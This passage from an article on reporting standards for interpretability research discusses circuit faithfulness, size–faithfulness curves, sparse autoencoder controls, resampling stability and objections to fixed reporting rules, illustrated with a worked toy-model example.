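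| Training produced these features | The same method on random weights, or with part of the dictionary frozen | Published, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* |
| The model uses this circuit | A nonsense task with the same inputs, and a type of input that the search never used | Inferred |
| The circuit is specific to this task | Circuits for other tasks | Inferred |

Passing one comparison does not make up for leaving out another. The greater-than circuit beats large random circuits even though about half of its edges are unnecessary, and Li and Subramani's EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP blocks beat matched random sets without being specific to their tasks. A paper that has only compared its circuit with random ones can fairly say that the circuit outperforms random subsets, but "We identify the circuit for this task" also implies that the circuit is minimal, specific to the task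 and used by the model.

### Published advice on size and faithfulness

Pruning researchers ran into many of these problems first. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock et al., 2020) found that most papers described the trade-off between size and accuracy with three points or fewer, and often with just one. Authors also used "compression ratio" in two senses. For a network cut to a tenth of its size, some would report 10 (the original size divided by the new size) and others 0.9 (the share removed). Even the figures for unpruned networks varied, with papers reporting anywhere from 371 million to 1.5 billion arithmetic operations for AlexNet, a well-known image classifier.

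Blalock and colleagues recommend the first definition of the ratio. They ask authors to test at least three combinations of dataset and network, to plot results for at least five ratios (such as 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32) next to the curves of competing methods, and to run every method with the same code as far as possible. They also ask for means and standard deviations.

Their own experiments show why a single point can mislead. On one network, a ranking that multiplied each weight by its gradient beat the alternatives at compression ratios below 10 but not at higher ones. At a ratio of 16, a pruned network's accuracy was 88% with one random seed and 61% with another. Ranking weights across the whole network gave better accuracy than ranking them within each layer when the pruned networks had the same number of weights, but worse accuracy when they used the same number of operations.

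For circuits, the MIB benchmark already uses curves that show faithfulness across a range of circuit sizes. In the shared task based on it, Arad and colleagues required teams to submit several circuits or a score for every component, so no team could pick one favourable size. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* reports a circuit in a Gemma model with a faithfulness of only 0.07 at the chosen threshold. As the threshold was lowered, faithfulness approached 1, but slowly and with reversals, which a result at a single threshold would not have shown.

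A paper that reports a faithfulness score should also describe the ablation in full. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely and to consider which task they expect the circuit to perform. The term "mean ablation" alone is not precise enough. When they computed the mean from more three-name sentences, the indirect-object circuit's faithfulness rose steadily. Faithfulness was also consistently higher when the two names appeared in one order than in the other. A paper should therefore state which sentences the mean comes from and how many.

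Because scores vary so widely between prompts, Miller and colleagues also want the worst case reported alongside the average.

### Published advice on variation, controls and assumptions

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the stability of every circuit. They suggest repeating the search on at least 100 resampled versions of the dataset and calling a circuit stable only if pairs of the resulting circuits share, on average, more than 80% of their combined edges. Two circuits of 100 edges each would have to share at least 89. The average in their own bootstrap experiments was 56%, or about 72 shared edges for circuits of that size. They describe the 80% threshold as tentative and note that their measure treats all edges as equally important, so it could miss a stable core when the other edges change.

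They also ask researchers to justify their settings, to report when a circuit appears only under certain settings, and to vary the counterfactual input. In GPT-2 small, they made counterfactuals by adding noise to the token embeddings, and changing the amount of noise changed which edges counted as important.

Two recommendations concern rivals for learned features. Arora and colleagues want papers on new dictionary-learning methods to include a comparison with MLP neurons. Without one, nobody knows how much the dictionary adds, and neurons need no extra training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* sets out a four-step protocol for new SAE designs:

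1. Train the three frozen versions alongside the new SAE, with the same data and settings.
2. Score all four on whichever metrics the authors use to argue that the SAE has learned meaningful features.
3. Repeat with several random seeds where feasible.
4. Read the gap on each metric separately, with no overall pass or fail.

Clearly outperforming the frozen versions is stronger evidence that a new design has learned real features. The third step is the hardest to follow, and the paper's own interpretability scores each come from a single run.

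*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this kind of control to the whole field. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper reproduces the effect in a BERT model with random weights. When the model was given 300 sentences from film reviews, some directions in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe could partly predict the sentiment.

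A correction for multiple comparisons would remove the correlations. According to the paper, a more serious problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same model equally well. It recommends that researchers state what they are explaining and on which inputs, test the result against a randomised version of the model or data, and give a range of uncertainty. Where the evidence doesn't single out one explanation, they should report the whole set. By that standard, researchers should describe the set of 75 copying circuits in the Pythia models, since each one outperformed every random alternative.

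Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that a paper claiming a circuit causes a behaviour should list the assumptions behind the claim, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. One such assumption is that ablation does not activate a normally dormant parallel route. A high faithfulness score does not test this assumption, because the dormant route could be producing the score.

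An audit of 30 papers found none with a section on such assumptions, but this is weak evidence because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details, and could not have seen a section in the main text. A smaller audit searched the main text of ten papers and also found no dedicated section, although six discussed their assumptions in part. That evidence is more convincing, but it comes from one coder and hand-picked papers.

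### A minimum report

The table lists most of this advice. The right-hand column gives example entries for the ten-component model, whose reported circuit is A, B, C and I. That model has no prompts or random seeds, so the entries for tuning, held-out data and resampling are made up.

| What to report | Status | Entry for the ten-component model |
|---|---|---|
| The claim and the target | Published | Four components reach a faithfulness of at least 0.9 |
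| Fill value and empty-circuit score | Published | Each ablated component contributes 0; the empty circuit scores 0 |
| Unit, total, and anything left running but not counted | Inferred | 4 of 10 components, each counted once for all token positions; nothing left out |
| Size–faithfulness curves for the method and its rivals | Published | See the next table |
| Tuning effort for each method | Inferred | Five settings for the method and five for each ranking that has settings |
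| Held-out data | Standard in benchmarks | Circuit selected on 300 prompts and scored on 100 others |
| Variation over seeds and resamples | Published | In 100 resamples, A, B and C always appear, I appears in 60 and J in the other 40 |

The tuning row is there because settings can affect results as much as the choice of method. Blalock and colleagues found that changing how a network was retrained after the same kind of pruning affected accuracy nearly as much as switching to another pruning method. If authors try 200 settings for their own method and one for its rival, any advantage they report may come only from the extra tuning.

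For the curves, suppose the method adds components in the order A, B, I, C, D. The best subset at each size is the one whose score is closest to the full model's. A computer can find it here by trying all 1,023 non-empty subsets.

| Faithfulness with | 1 component | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The method | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Random subsets, on average | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
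| Ranking by activation size | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Ranking by contribution | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Best subset | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The method's own curve is flat between two and three components, which reveals the useless component I even without a baseline. A paper that reported only the four-component circuit would hide this. With up to five components, the method beats ranking by activation size, except at three, where they tie. But ranking by contribution, which takes one ablation per component, matches the method with one or two components and beats it with three or four.

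The resamples show which components are selected reliably, which the curves don't. Any two of the 100 circuits are either identical or share A, B and C out of the five components they contain between them. The average overlap is 80.6%, just above the threshold that Méloux and colleagues suggest. If components I and J had appeared 50 times each, the average would be 79.8%, and the circuit would fall below it. That change is trivial, so the threshold is less informative here than a list of how often each component appears. The list shows that A, B and C are reliable and that the fourth place could go to either I or J, which are both useless.

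An honest abstract for this circuit might read: "Four of ten components retain 90% of the score when the others contribute nothing. Only 4% of random sets of four do as well, but exhaustive search and ranking by contribution each find a set of three that does." A compression ratio of 2.5 would also be correct and would sound more impressive.

### Objections to reporting rules

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* addresses the most practical objection to controls, the compute they require, by arguing that many are feasible even for large models. Shuffling labels or rotating the activations at one layer takes at most one extra run of the model. Twenty random controls are enough to test for significance at the 0.05 level, because the smallest possible p-value with B controls is 1/(B + 1), or 0.048 when B is 20.

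That holds for a single claim. If a paper tests each of 100 edges, Shi and colleagues' correction lowers the threshold from 5% to 0.0005, which takes 1,999 controls to reach. The argument also works less well for SAEs, because each random control needs a newly trained SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, training each SAE took about 12 hours on a single high-end GPU. One new design and its three frozen versions, with three seeds each, would take 144 GPU-hours at one layer and one sparsity level. That is manageable for a model with a few billion parameters but could be too much for a dictionary with millions of features.

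The compute needed for resampling also varies by method. Attribution methods score every edge on every example and then average, so a researcher can store the scores and average them again for each resample. Running the resulting circuits takes extra compute, but much less than repeating a search. Learned masks need a new training run for each resample, so a dozen runs may be the practical limit. A reasonable rule would require papers to report the number of runs and the spread between them, without requiring 100 runs.

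Others may object that interpretability has no agreed standard to report against. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of that branch of statistics, finds no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods, including SAEs and probes, on whether their results are falsifiable, reproducible and useful for prediction, and none meets all three criteria. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that researchers can still define their task so that the explanation they favour ranks first.

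These are good reasons not to set a universal pass mark, but they strengthen the case for disclosure. Papers use different fill values and targets, so each paper should report its own. Authors can make a claim about minimality without computing the true minimum, as long as they name the search that failed to find a smaller circuit, so that another team can try to improve on it.

Exploratory work should face lighter reporting requirements. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts studies meant to generate hypotheses, and Lin and Liu apply their rule only to papers that use causal language. Early work on a new behaviour would suffer if every interesting neuron needed seven controls. However, an exemption based on wording is easy to exploit, because authors can replace "causes" with "is associated with" and keep the same headline number. A better rule is that any paper reporting a compression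 ratio should state the fill value, the unit and the total, because the ratio is a comparison even if the paper is labelled exploratory.

The hardest objection to answer is that any fixed list of baselines can become a target. Faithfulness scores show how this could go wrong. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* compared pairs of same-size circuits found by the same method. In 13–24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that was more faithful under resample ablation did worse on a separate measure of performance. For EAP-IG, the share rose from 24% to 46% under mean ablation, which is close to chance. If reviewers rewarded higher faithfulness at a given size, researchers would often have a reason to publish the worse circuit.

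A private test set, such as the one Mueller and colleagues keep for MIB, prevents researchers from fitting a method to the test examples, but not from exploiting a weakness in the metric. For example, a method could improve its CMD score by missing strongly harmful components, because of the flaw that Edin and colleagues identified.

Lin and Liu expect some authors to fill required sections with boilerplate, and they want reviewers to look for assumptions that a specific result could contradict. It would also help to tie each comparison to a claim, as the first table does, and to ask for the strongest baseline known at the time. A fixed list written in 2024 might well have specified MLP outputs ranked by integrated gradients as the neuron baseline. Authors could have kept beating that baseline even after Arora and colleagues showed that MLP activations were a much stronger one. A rule that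 asked for the strongest known baseline would have required them to switch as soon as that result appeared.
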